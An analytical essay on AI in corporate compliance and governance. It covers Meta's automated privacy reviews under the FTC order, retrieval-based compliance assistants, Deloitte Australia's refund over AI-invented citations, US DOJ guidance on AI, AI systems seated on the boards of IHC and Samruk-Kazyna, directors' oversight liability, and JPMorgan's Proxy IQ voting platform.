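Radical Compliance warns against reading too much into the memo, which mentions automation but not AI, and notes that Meta had overhired in the early 2020s. The cuts are therefore weak evidence that AI replaced expert reviewers, but better evidence that Meta used some of the time it saved to reduce staff instead of spending it all on harder cases.

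The FTC's order requires an independent assessor to test Meta's privacy programme every two years. The assessor must explain its sampling and testing, and must not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. It must also assess any safeguard that Meta changes during a period. By the order's timetable, the current period runs from April 2025 to April 2027, so the first assessment to cover the automated process at length is due in mid-2027. The assessment will go to the FTC, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

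The public has seen little of the earlier assessments. The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found in 2021 that the programme's foundations were in place but that it needed substantial further work. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, from 2023, quotes that conclusion but blacks out the findings on privacy review. In the same document, the FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing anything new until the assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps. Meta (2024) answered that the next assessment, the first to cover a full two years, had found significant progress.

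Since then, Meta and the FTC have argued mainly about who may change the order. An appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. Neither the FTC nor the assessor appears to have commented publicly on the automated reviews.

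Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, answers for the programme as a whole because he must certify that Meta complies with the order. According to an FTC fact sheet, this exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties. Responsibility for a single feature is less clear. Under the old process, an expert could object and the dispute could reach Zuckerberg. When software approves a feature immediately, no expert reviews it or has the chance to object.

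### Sorting cases to ration reviewers

When reviewers' time is limited, sorting projects by risk can catch more serious risks than giving every project the same attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of Meta's 1,800 monthly projects carry a serious risk and that reviewers have 9,000 hours. If they spend five hours on each project and catch half of the serious risks, they find 45. If software instead sends them 180 projects, including 72 of the 90 risky ones, they can spend 50 hours on each. If they then catch 90% of the serious risks they see, they find about 65.

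In this example, sorting works better as long as the software sends the reviewers more than 50 of the 90 risky projects. The gain also depends on Meta keeping its reviewers. If Meta halved their hours and the shorter reviews caught only 70% of the serious risks, the reviewers would find about 50, barely more than before.

The other 18 risky projects launch without human review. Some may still be safe, because the software imposes requirements on them too. For the rest, Meta depends on audits, monitoring and complaints. An audit of 100 randomly chosen projects from the 1,620 that the software handled alone would include, on average, about one of the 18. Some harm will also be permanent by the time anyone notices. EPIC describes how Meta's AI app showed users' questions about rashes and relationships in a public feed, and many users did not realise their questions were public. Closing such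 a feed does not make other people forget what they read there. It is not publicly known whether that feature went through an automated review.

Complaints from inside the company will not correct this kind of error. A product team complains when a harmless feature waits two weeks for an expert, but it is pleased when a risky feature gets instant approval, and nobody else knows. Managers who respond to complaints will therefore tend to send fewer and fewer cases to human reviewers.

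### What the product team gains by its answers

The software can only sort projects by the information it has, and in the 2025 process much of that came from the team that wanted to launch. NPR reports that Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch. Teams get an immediate decision if their answers point to low risk, but may face questions, extra work and delay if their answers point to high risk. Meta says that privacy is also a core part of engineers' performance evaluations, but this helps only if someone finds out when an answer was wrong.

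A team can answer the questionnaire honestly and still miss a risk. For example, a team building a feature that recommends local groups might say that it doesn't use health data, because it uses only lists of group members. But if one of the groups is for people with diabetes, its list may reveal who has the condition. A privacy expert would probably have asked which groups the feature covers, but if the form accepts "no", the team just goes on to the next question.

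bunq made a similar case against questionnaires for bank customers, and some of Meta's own engineers distrust them too. Katriel Cohn-Gordon of Meta compares them to asking programmers to fill in a form about their software tests and send screenshots as proof. Cohn-Gordon (2026), in *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*, proposes that companies define their requirements in advance and check the code automatically.

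This works well for a rule such as Meta's own example, that the company must delete a user's data within a certain time when asked. It might also have caught an error in Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Meta had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC's 2023 document, for about a year the Android app did not check whether all the children in a new group chat had approval to talk to one another. A reviewer who read only a description of the app would have missed the error.

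Automated checks are less useful for requirements nobody has thought of. Meta says that senior experts make the important decisions about new kinds of product, and that the company then turns those decisions into rules. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but one lenient decision about chatbots can then govern every similar product that follows, which is close to what EPIC feared.

AI that fills in the forms may reduce careless omissions, especially if it compares a team's answers with the code. Protti does not say whether Meta's AI makes this comparison, or which prevails if the answers and the code conflict. A simpler protection would be for Meta to send every product that is for minors or involves health data to a human reviewer, regardless of the team's answers. The FTC's order already requires a written report for both kinds of product.

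### Effort and error rates

Meta publishes many figures about its effort, including $8 billion of spending on privacy and 1,800 reviews a month. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) reports more than 200,000 hours of auditing for a single assessment. Meta has not published how often the software misses a risk, how often experts change its first assessment, or what the audits of automated decisions found. Protti writes of "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no measure of them.

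The order does not force Meta to do better because, as Meta pointed out in 2024, it contains no benchmarks for an effective programme. One of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement had wanted benchmarks, and the other had wanted Meta to publish more about its privacy practices. There is good reason to ask for evidence. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy and other matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. That case was not about the review of new products.

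To judge Protti's claim, an outsider would need to know what share of projects launch without a person assessing them, with separate figures for products aimed at minors. They would also need to know how often experts reach a different conclusion from the software's when they assess the same project without seeing its answer. The number of serious problems per 1,000 launches would help too, but only if the comparison accounts for how difficult the projects are. The software handles the easier projects, so they should cause fewer problems than those that people review, even if the software is worse at assessing risk.

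Meta could solve this problem by having experts fully review a random one in twenty of the automated cases before launch. In the example above, that would be 81 projects a month. Over a year, the sample would include about 11 risky projects that the software had wrongly kept from human review, enough for a rough estimate of its error rate.

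## AI that answers compliance questions and drafts assurance reports

Meta says its review software applies rules that people wrote in advance. A compliance assistant built on a language model also starts from written rules, but it writes a new answer to every question, so nobody can approve its answers beforehand. The employee has to judge the answer herself, even though she usually asked because she did not know the rule.

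*The Evolution of AI Compliance Assistance from Reactive Support to Co-Agency* (Höhener, 2026) describes how a banking group introduced an AI compliance assistant and what it learned. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results.

### From question to answer

Suppose a bank employee asks an AI system whether she may accept an €80 concert ticket from a supplier. The bank has already loaded its policies into the system, which cuts them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

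The system turns her question into a list in the same way and compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their size. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The system gives the language model the question, the passages with the highest scores (say, the top five), and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model's reply usually cites them.

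Unlike with an ordinary chatbot, the bank can change a policy without retraining the model, and the employee can open the source. But the answer can still be wrong in several ways. Suppose the bank's policy allows gifts worth up to €100 if a manager approves them in advance, while its purchasing rules ban any benefit from a supplier competing for a contract.

The search may return the wrong document, such as a foreign subsidiary's gift policy, which has a higher limit, or last year's version of the right policy, which did not require approval. The model may misstate the right passage in its summary, so that "must approve in advance" becomes advice to let the manager know. The search may also miss the exception in the purchasing rules, because they use the words "benefits" and "tenders" rather than "gifts" or "tickets". The relevant passage may then rank sixth when the system retrieves only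 five.

If she opens the cited passage, she can see at once that the summary is false. She can also catch the wrong document if she notices the subsidiary's name, and the outdated rule if the passage has a date. She can't catch the missing exception this way, because the answer matches its source. The bank has to prevent that error by storing exceptions with the rules they limit and testing the assistant on questions whose answers depend on an exception.

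Small error rates also add up. If each of these four things went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right for only about 81% of questions.

### Four tensions

Höhener names four tensions in using such assistants: an illusion of authority, blurred accountability, a loss of contextual judgment, and widening gaps in awareness. The invented concert ticket can illustrate all four.

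An authority illusion arises if the employee takes the assistant's answer for a ruling by the compliance function, although nobody there has seen her question. The risk resembles automation bias, but the bank adds to it by running the assistant on its own system and having it cite bank policy. She might be more doubtful of a public chatbot. A warning that answers may contain errors will probably not change much if managers also tell staff to ask the assistant before they call anyone.

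When the tool's answer is wrong, it is unclear who is accountable. The employee followed the bank's tool, the compliance officer wrote a correct policy, the IT department kept the system running, and the supplier never promised that every answer would be right. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their core business. Ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance. Three regarded the provider or developer as accountable for the system. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own networks, and many worked for software companies, so the results are weak evidence about banks. Still, the problem appears to be common even where AI is well established.

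A compliance officer adds contextual judgment on the telephone. She would ask who the supplier is and whether the employee is about to choose between that supplier and a competitor. She may also remember that the same supplier invited two colleagues last month. A good AI assistant can ask some of these questions, but it cannot use facts that nobody has given it.

When an AI assistant answers compliance questions, both employees and the compliance team can become less informed. Employees who look up every answer may learn less about the rules and so fail to notice when they should ask. The compliance team gets fewer calls and knows less about what staff are doing. It could read the assistant's logs, where several questions about one supplier would stand out. But staff who know that someone reads the logs may stop asking about embarrassing matters, where advice is most useful.

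Höhener's four-phase framework is meant to guide managers from reactive assistants, which answer when someone asks, towards agentic systems that reason together with staff. A more agentic assistant might notice the concert in the employee's calendar, check the supplier against open tenders and fill in the gift register. It could then catch the missing exception, because it would no longer depend on how she worded her question. But accountability would also be harder to assign, because she may not know there was anything to decide. A bank need not aim for the last phase. It could reasonably let the assistant look up tenders by itself but leave gift approvals to managers.

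### A test on 120 compliance tasks

There is little public evidence on how often such systems are right in compliance work. Holmes (2025), in *Where in the Loop?*, reports a test of six AI models on 120 tasks, including assessing risks, interpreting policies and drafting executive briefings. Her employer, EQS Group, ran the test. It sells compliance software, so it has an interest in persuading firms that AI is ready for this work if they buy the right product.

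On tasks with clear rules, such as classifying policies or ranking risks, models routinely scored above 90%. On data analysis, the best model scored 88% and the worst 28%. Scores varied more between models as tasks became more open-ended. The two strongest models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, were right more than 85% of the time overall. Holmes's article does not explain how EQS marked the open-ended answers, which matters because two experienced compliance officers may disagree about whether a briefing is good.

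The test produced only three clear hallucinations, meaning invented content, a rate of 0.71%. Six models answering 120 tasks would give 720 answers, but that rate implies only about 420, so it presumably covers only some types of task. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be 2%. More importantly, a model that scores 85% is still wrong about one time in seven, and hardly any of those errors can have been hallucinations. Most were presumably ordinary mistakes that an employee would find hard to spot, such as applying a real rule to the wrong situation.

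A multi-step review of conflicts of interest gives a better idea of where people are needed. Models could reliably categorise an employee's disclosure, send it to the right person and assess the risk. They did worse at working out what further information the reviewer needed and at recommending what to do. bunq's analysts also failed at these steps, so handing them back to people does not guarantee that they will do them well.

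Holmes concludes that people should check decisions where errors have the most serious legal or ethical consequences, such as closing a case, making an exception in sanctions screening or approving an expensive business partner, rather than check every output. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a reviewer who sees only the finished file may not learn what the model left out. Her advice to avoid broad chatbots and use AI built for compliance has less support, because the two best performers in her employer's test were general-purpose models and she gives no score for a specialised product.

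The scores are out of date. Holmes reports that the newest models beat older ones by 17 percentage points within nine months, and AI companies have since replaced both leading models with far more capable ones. Today's assistants would probably do much better on the same tasks. But a better model cannot apply an exception that the search did not find, and employees may be less inclined to look for errors when there are fewer of them.

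### Deloitte Australia's assurance report

In an assurance report, an outside firm examines a system or a set of accounts and tells others how far they can rely on it. In December 2024, Australia's employment department commissioned one from Deloitte, a consulting and accounting firm, for about A$440,000. The department wanted to know whether the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare, worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it.

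Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that a journalist asked it about several references on 22 August. Deloitte had cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she had confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Deloitte had also given a real article by Terry Carney a false title and used it to support a point about modular software design, although the article was about conditions on welfare payments.

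The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Johnson (2025), in *Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report*, identifies the case as Amato v the Commonwealth (2019). That case concerned an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, so it was an important precedent for a report on automated penalties.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. In a further message, a department official demanded a check of every reference and a Deloitte representative's "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the corrected report. Deloitte staff apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations, without mentioning AI. But on 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance in writing that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to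 summarise a legal case, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected in a letter dated 8 September. She wrote that her department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked the firm to correct its statement to the Department of Finance and to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11.

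Deloitte sent the department a new version of its report on 26 September, and the department put it online a week later. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value.

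News coverage emphasized the revised report's disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese business site, presents as a detail missing from the original. Deloitte's covering letter says the department had agreed to this use for the technical part of the work. Its list of changes includes no similar disclosure about the citations or the court case. A reader of the new methodology section could therefore learn about the approved use of AI without learning about the use that probably caused the problems.

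Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since the main task was to examine an IT system, and false references would not change how that system works. But references let readers check an argument without trusting its author, and the Carney citation suggests that someone added sources to a finished argument without reading them. A retrieval system limited to real documents would have prevented most of the invented books, but someone could still have cited a real article for something it does not say.

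It is only partly known who answered for the report. In Bovens's terms, the department acted as a forum because it demanded an explanation, judged it and obtained a refund. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review of the errors. The firm called this review independent, although it was examining its own work. The department blacked out the names of Deloitte's staff in the letters, so readers cannot tell from them whether any individual faced consequences. The refund did nothing for welfare recipients, who had the strongest interest in a reliable examination of the penalty system.

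The errors were discovered because the report was public and a specialist happened to read it. Most compliance documents have no such reader. If an AI system invents a precedent in an internal memo, the memo's only readers may be a busy manager and, years later, an investigator.

### What US prosecutors ask

When American prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, or what settlement to offer, they consider how good its compliance programme was. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out what they should look for. Companies have good reason to follow it even though it is not a law, because a good programme can lead to milder treatment.

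The Justice Department added questions about AI to its guidance for prosecutors in September 2024, after its second-highest official called for stiffer sentences for criminals who use the technology. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* reports that one concern was that AI could generate false approvals and documents. Other questions cover the company's own use of AI in its business and compliance work. According to the text quoted by Mondaq, prosecutors should ask whether controls keep the technology reliable, lawful and limited to its intended purposes, how the company enforces accountability for it, and how it trains employees. They should also ask, "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?"

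Holmes's article cannot answer that last question, which is the most demanding, because it gives no human score for the 120 tasks. A model that scores 85% is better than compliance officers who would have got 75% of the tasks right, but worse than officers who would have got 95%. A bank could find out how its own officers compare by giving them and the assistant the same 100 old questions and having someone mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. With 100 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the bank would need several hundred to detect a small difference.

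On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche supplemented the guidance with a nine-page memo. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires, but defines the term broadly enough to include ordinary business software. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo contains six principles and creates no new legal obligations. A company does not become criminally liable just because its AI did something unexpected, but it cannot escape liability by handing a task to AI. People remain responsible if they took part with the state of mind that the offence requires, which for some offences includes deliberately avoiding knowledge of the facts.

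*AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, March 2026) reads the 2024 questions as a sign that the department saw AI as a source of new compliance problems. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the memo also warns that AI can create new ways to commit crimes, but it puts AI under the same long-standing rules as everything else. Prosecutors may give credit to a programme that failed to prevent misconduct if it devoted suitable resources to the risk. Finding a problem early enough to fix and report it counts strongly in a company's favour.

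The memo is stricter about delegation. Prosecutors are to examine what the company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls suited the risk. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), task force co-chair Stephen Weiss also asks companies to monitor AI in real time and welcome independent testing. A bank can meet these expectations fairly easily if its assistant only answers questions, but this becomes much harder once the assistant fills in registers or approves requests.

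Robinson reports that prosecutors should also ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the AI did. For the concert ticket, that would mean keeping the question, the answer, the passages the search found and the version of the policy then in force. A log of the model's output does not show that a person checked it, so the bank would have to record the check as well. Such a record might have helped Deloitte, because an employee who had to note where she looked up each book would have found that one of them did not exist.

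Keeping these records can conflict with privacy. Some companies protect confidential information about customers and staff through zero data retention, an arrangement in which their AI supplier stores neither questions nor answers. Under the memo, prosecutors should specifically test whether this choice is reasonable. A bank can choose zero data retention and still keep its own logs, but investigators can then demand those logs, including employees' awkward questions about gifts and conflicts of interest. It is still unclear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted its logs to comply with a privacy law.

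## AI in the boardroom and in shareholder voting

The people who run a firm's compliance work answer, directly or through managers, to its board of directors, and some boards now use AI themselves. A board makes the largest decisions, such as whether to buy another company or dismiss the chief executive, and monitors the managers who make the rest. It answers to the shareholders, who can vote its members out. Most directors of large companies are part-time. They meet perhaps eight times a year and know the company mainly from papers its managers write.

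AI can help before a meeting by summarising board papers or suggesting questions. During a meeting, it can analyse a proposal while the directors discuss it. Boards mostly use AI in these ways, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* by the Kazakh lawyer Ospanov (2025). The directors still make the decisions in these cases, however much the AI influences them. A few companies have given an AI system a seat on the board. If the seat has a vote, the system's output counts towards the result even when no director agrees with it.

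### An AI observer in Abu Dhabi

In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC) gave an AI system called Aiden Insight an observer seat on its board. IHC was the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, and Fortune (2024) put its value at $238 billion. A board observer attends meetings and may speak, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office described Aiden Insight's seat as non-voting. IHC (2024) announced that the system would analyse data and assess risks for the board, and that the Emirati AI company G42 had worked on it with Microsoft.

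Making Aiden Insight a board observer is a modest legal step because an observer has none of a director's powers or duties. Aiden Insight's advice has no effect until directors act on it, and they are then presumably accountable for the result, as they would be if they had followed a consultant's bad advice.

The system's independence is more doubtful. IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also chaired G42, so a director who questioned the advice would have been questioning a product of the chairman's other company. IHC (2025) reported that by February 2025 the system had worked closely with senior executives as well as the board and was "executing strategic tasks". A board is supposed to test what executives propose, which is harder if both start from the same analysis.

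IHC is also the main source on how well the system works. After the system's first board meeting, on 6 May 2024, IHC (2024) announced that its analysis had enabled the board to make well-informed decisions. Outsiders cannot tell from this announcement whether the directors would have decided differently without the system.

### A voting member in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in railways, energy, mining and other industries. On 26 September 2025 the government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and draws on board decisions since 2008. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategy,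 finance and governance.

At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI presented figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, also reports 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, but only 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier figures are odd because they show fewer contracts than suppliers. The press office may have mistyped a number, but a director should question such a figure before relying on the others.

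SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund does not appear to have published how SKAI voted. The board has eight members, including SKAI, and decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote matters most when the other seven split four to three and it can create a tie by siding with the three.

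Ospanov doubts that Kazakh law allows any of this. Under the law on joint-stock companies, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person", meaning a human being. When an association of minority shareholders asked about this, the fund cited a special law under which its shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that the special law determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. His reading is the more natural one, since the power to elect directors does not usually include the power to ignore the qualifications for the post.

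Ospanov also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when directors vote without gathering, as they did for 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025. If an employee signs for SKAI, a court might see this as delegation, which the law forbids. But hardly anyone can bring the matter to court, because only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against, may challenge a board decision, and the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. He therefore advises investors who do business with the fund to obtain a written promise of compensation in case a decision proves invalid.

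Official descriptions of SKAI have since become more cautious. The fund first told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its later sustainability reporting, counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft document for listing the state railway company in Hong Kong, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

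The fund was right to drop the word "independent". An independent director should have no ties to the company that could bias her judgement, but SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, the fund is also building AI assistants for procurement, finance and other departments, and plans to combine them in a single assistant called SKAI. The board would then monitor departments that use a system closely related to one of its own members.

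After SKAI joined the board, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a law that treats AI as a tool. Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence* explains that owners, holders and users are responsible according to their role. On this view, somebody else answers for every vote that SKAI casts, but the general rule does not specify whether that is the fund, the staff who operate the system, the other directors or the government. SKAI itself is not accountable in Bovens's sense, although it holds one of the board's eight votes.

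IT specialists who spoke to the news site Fergana dismissed the appointment as "a publicity stunt", though one thought such a system could be useful if the fund trained it on well-organised data. There is still no public evidence that it has improved the board's decisions. On 1 December 2026 Tokayev criticised the fund for bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards, and ordered a reform plan within a month. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that he also saw a conflict of interest in procurement, because the fund writes its own rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance. These problems predate SKAI, but it was supposed to make the fund more transparent, and its first report was on procurement.

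### A lift accident and a lawsuit

Boards elsewhere are more likely to encounter AI as a source of information that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a lift manufacturer is incorporated in Delaware, like most of the largest American companies. It buys an AI system that reads engineers' notes and customers' complaints and raises an alert when they point to a dangerous fault. The board's safety committee receives a summary every quarter. Engineers start writing that certain lifts "settle late", but the system does not connect this phrase with worn brakes, and the summary lists no serious faults. Then a lift falls, killing two people, and the company pays $200 million in compensation and fines.

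Shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. Showing that the directors were careless will probably not be enough. Delaware allows companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. The exemption does not cover bad faith, so the shareholders turn to the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case about a health-care company's illegal payments to doctors.

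Under the Delaware Supreme Court's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable for oversight failures if they utterly failed to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Either way, they must have known they were not doing their duty. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, much as bunq's staff failed to follow up alerts. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though the system had not worked.

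For the lift company, much depends on what the board knew about the AI system.

| What the shareholders can show | Likely result in Delaware |
|---|---|
| The system's reports went only to engineers, and the board had no process for discussing safety | The case can probably go ahead |
| The board discussed the reports every quarter, and nobody knew that the system missed brake faults | The case probably fails |
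| An auditor warned the board that the system had missed 12 of 40 known faults, and the board did nothing | The case can probably go ahead |

The first row resembles *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose after contaminated ice cream killed three people. Managers at the manufacturer, Blue Bell, had received reports of contamination, and the company argued that it had followed the food safety rules. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board had made no effort of its own to monitor food safety. Even an excellent AI system would therefore not protect the directors if it informed only managers.

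In a 2021 case about Boeing, shareholders alleged that the board ignored warnings, had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and treated the first of two 737 MAX crashes mainly as a public relations problem. A Delaware judge allowed the claim to proceed, and it settled for $237.5 million. Neither ruling found the directors liable, since both courts decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough to continue.

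The warning in the third row is about the AI system, not a lift. A board is more likely to receive such a warning if it has the system tested, which gives badly advised directors a reason not to test it. Deliberately avoiding the answer could itself be bad faith, but shareholders would struggle to prove it. The Caremark duty is rightly lenient, because few sensible people would become directors if every serious accident made them liable. But it mainly requires directors to try to stay informed, and puts little pressure on them to find out how often their AI is wrong.

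### Relying on a system that raised no alert

The directors may also argue that they relied on the quarterly summary. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from another person they reasonably believe to be an expert and whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is none of these, but the lift company's safety manager is an employee, so the directors could probably rely on a summary she prepared with AI and presented as her own. Their position is less certain if the system sends its summary straight to the committee.

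This gives companies a reason to make a named person responsible for AI output before it reaches the board. British financial regulation does something similar more broadly, by making senior managers responsible for the areas they run. But naming a manager protects the directors better than it protects passengers. If she has no way to check the summary, her approval doesn't make it more reliable.

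German law is harder on directors. Members of a company's management board can owe damages for ordinary carelessness, and they must prove that they were careful. In 2013 a Munich court ordered a former finance chief of Siemens to pay the company €15 million because its compliance system had been too weak to prevent bribery. The AmSouth directors defended themselves by pointing out that a compliance system existed, but that defence would not have been enough for him.

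Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered boards' reliance on experts in its 2011 ISION decision. Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* derives four requirements from it: the board must select the expert carefully, define the assignment clearly, check that the advice is plausible, and make its own independent assessment. German legal scholars have proposed applying these requirements to AI. The lift company could meet the first two by comparing several products and specifying which faults the system must find.

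The plausibility check is harder. A director can read the reasoning in a lawyer's opinion and notice a gap, even if she could not have written the opinion. When a monitoring system finds nothing, she has no reasoning to read, but she could ask the company to test the system on 40 past brake faults, including some that engineers had described in unusual words. If it missed 12 of them, she could see that without understanding the model.

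Freshfields adds that directors may breach their duties by not using AI, if it has become standard in their industry and they make decisions with worse information without it. A German board could then face a claim for relying too much on an AI system or for not using one. Boards already have to decide when they need an outside expert and how far to trust the advice, which makes this exposure less unfair.

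### Better informed, but still liable

There is a strong case for giving directors AI. ECGI's *Institutional Failures, AI and Corporate Governance*, in which the Australian legal scholars Steve Kourabas and Cheng-Yun Tsang summarise their own research, describes a long-standing complaint that boards lack the time and information to monitor managers. It quotes a description of well-meaning directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". At two minutes a page, a director needs more than 13 hours to read 400 pages before a meeting, while a 20-page summary would take her 40 minutes.

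AI could do more good by making directors less dependent on managers, who choose what goes into the board papers, than by saving directors time, since a summary can leave out the one page that mattered. At the lift company, a director with access to the engineers' notes could ask an AI system for every complaint about a lift that stopped late. She might find the problem herself, provided managers did not control which records the system could search.

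Having more information does not reduce a director's responsibility. Kourabas and Tsang (2025), in *The Board Monitoring Function*, conclude that individual directors remain responsible for a board's decisions when it uses AI. They also point out that Australia's rules on reliance and delegation assume a human adviser. In 2011, an Australian judge held that directors of the property group Centro should have read its accounts carefully enough to notice that large short-term debts were wrongly listed as long-term. The directors had relied on staff and outside auditors when they approved the accounts. The judge had little sympathy for complaints about the volume of paper, because a board can control what information it receives.

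A director who reads only an AI summary of the accounts would probably do no better in that court. She is liable for the contents of a document she has not read, and she has relied on a system she cannot question as she could an auditor. AI therefore reduces her work but not her responsibility. That is a good reason not to replace the papers with summaries, but a poor reason not to use AI to search for things the papers leave out. Directors who use AI in addition to their reading take on little extra risk and may discover more.

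Kourabas and Tsang would require boards to have access both to people who understand the AI and to people who understand the decision. They also want companies to disclose when a board has used AI, and outside auditors to examine the systems regularly. The audits are the most useful of these proposals, because they would produce error rates that directors now have little reason to ask for. Disclosure alone would be less useful, because shareholders would not learn from it whether anyone had checked the results.

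### JPMorgan's shareholder votes

Shareholders are short of time too. A large asset manager, which invests other people's money, may own shares in thousands of companies and has to vote on their directors, executive pay and mergers. Many pay proxy advisers to research these votes and recommend how to cast them. Two companies, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business.

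In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using external proxy advisors for votes at American companies and announced that it would use its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) reports that the business manages more than $7 trillion in client assets, while ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion, probably using a narrower definition. In a memo quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in its American voting.

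*New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's AI platform manages the voting process, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to the portfolio managers who run the funds. This suggests that people still decide the final vote. Giving AI the proxy adviser's work is a smaller step than giving it a vote of its own, as Samruk-Kazyna did. But if the platform casts the recommended vote unless a manager objects, most of its recommendations may become votes without anyone considering them.

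A firm of JPMorgan's size could afford a careful human check. At two hours for each of 3,000 meetings, the check would take 6,000 hours. Most American companies hold their meetings in spring, so if analysts had ten weeks of 40 hours each, 15 of them could do all the work. The firm might need fewer if they concentrated on contested elections, mergers and unusual pay plans.

When many investors follow the same adviser, one mistake in its report can affect votes across the market. The change reduces this risk because the investor does its own analysis. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had long complained about the advisers' "undue influence". The political climate also favoured the move. President Trump had recently ordered federal agencies to investigate the advisers, and Republican state officials had attacked them for supporting environmental and diversity policies.

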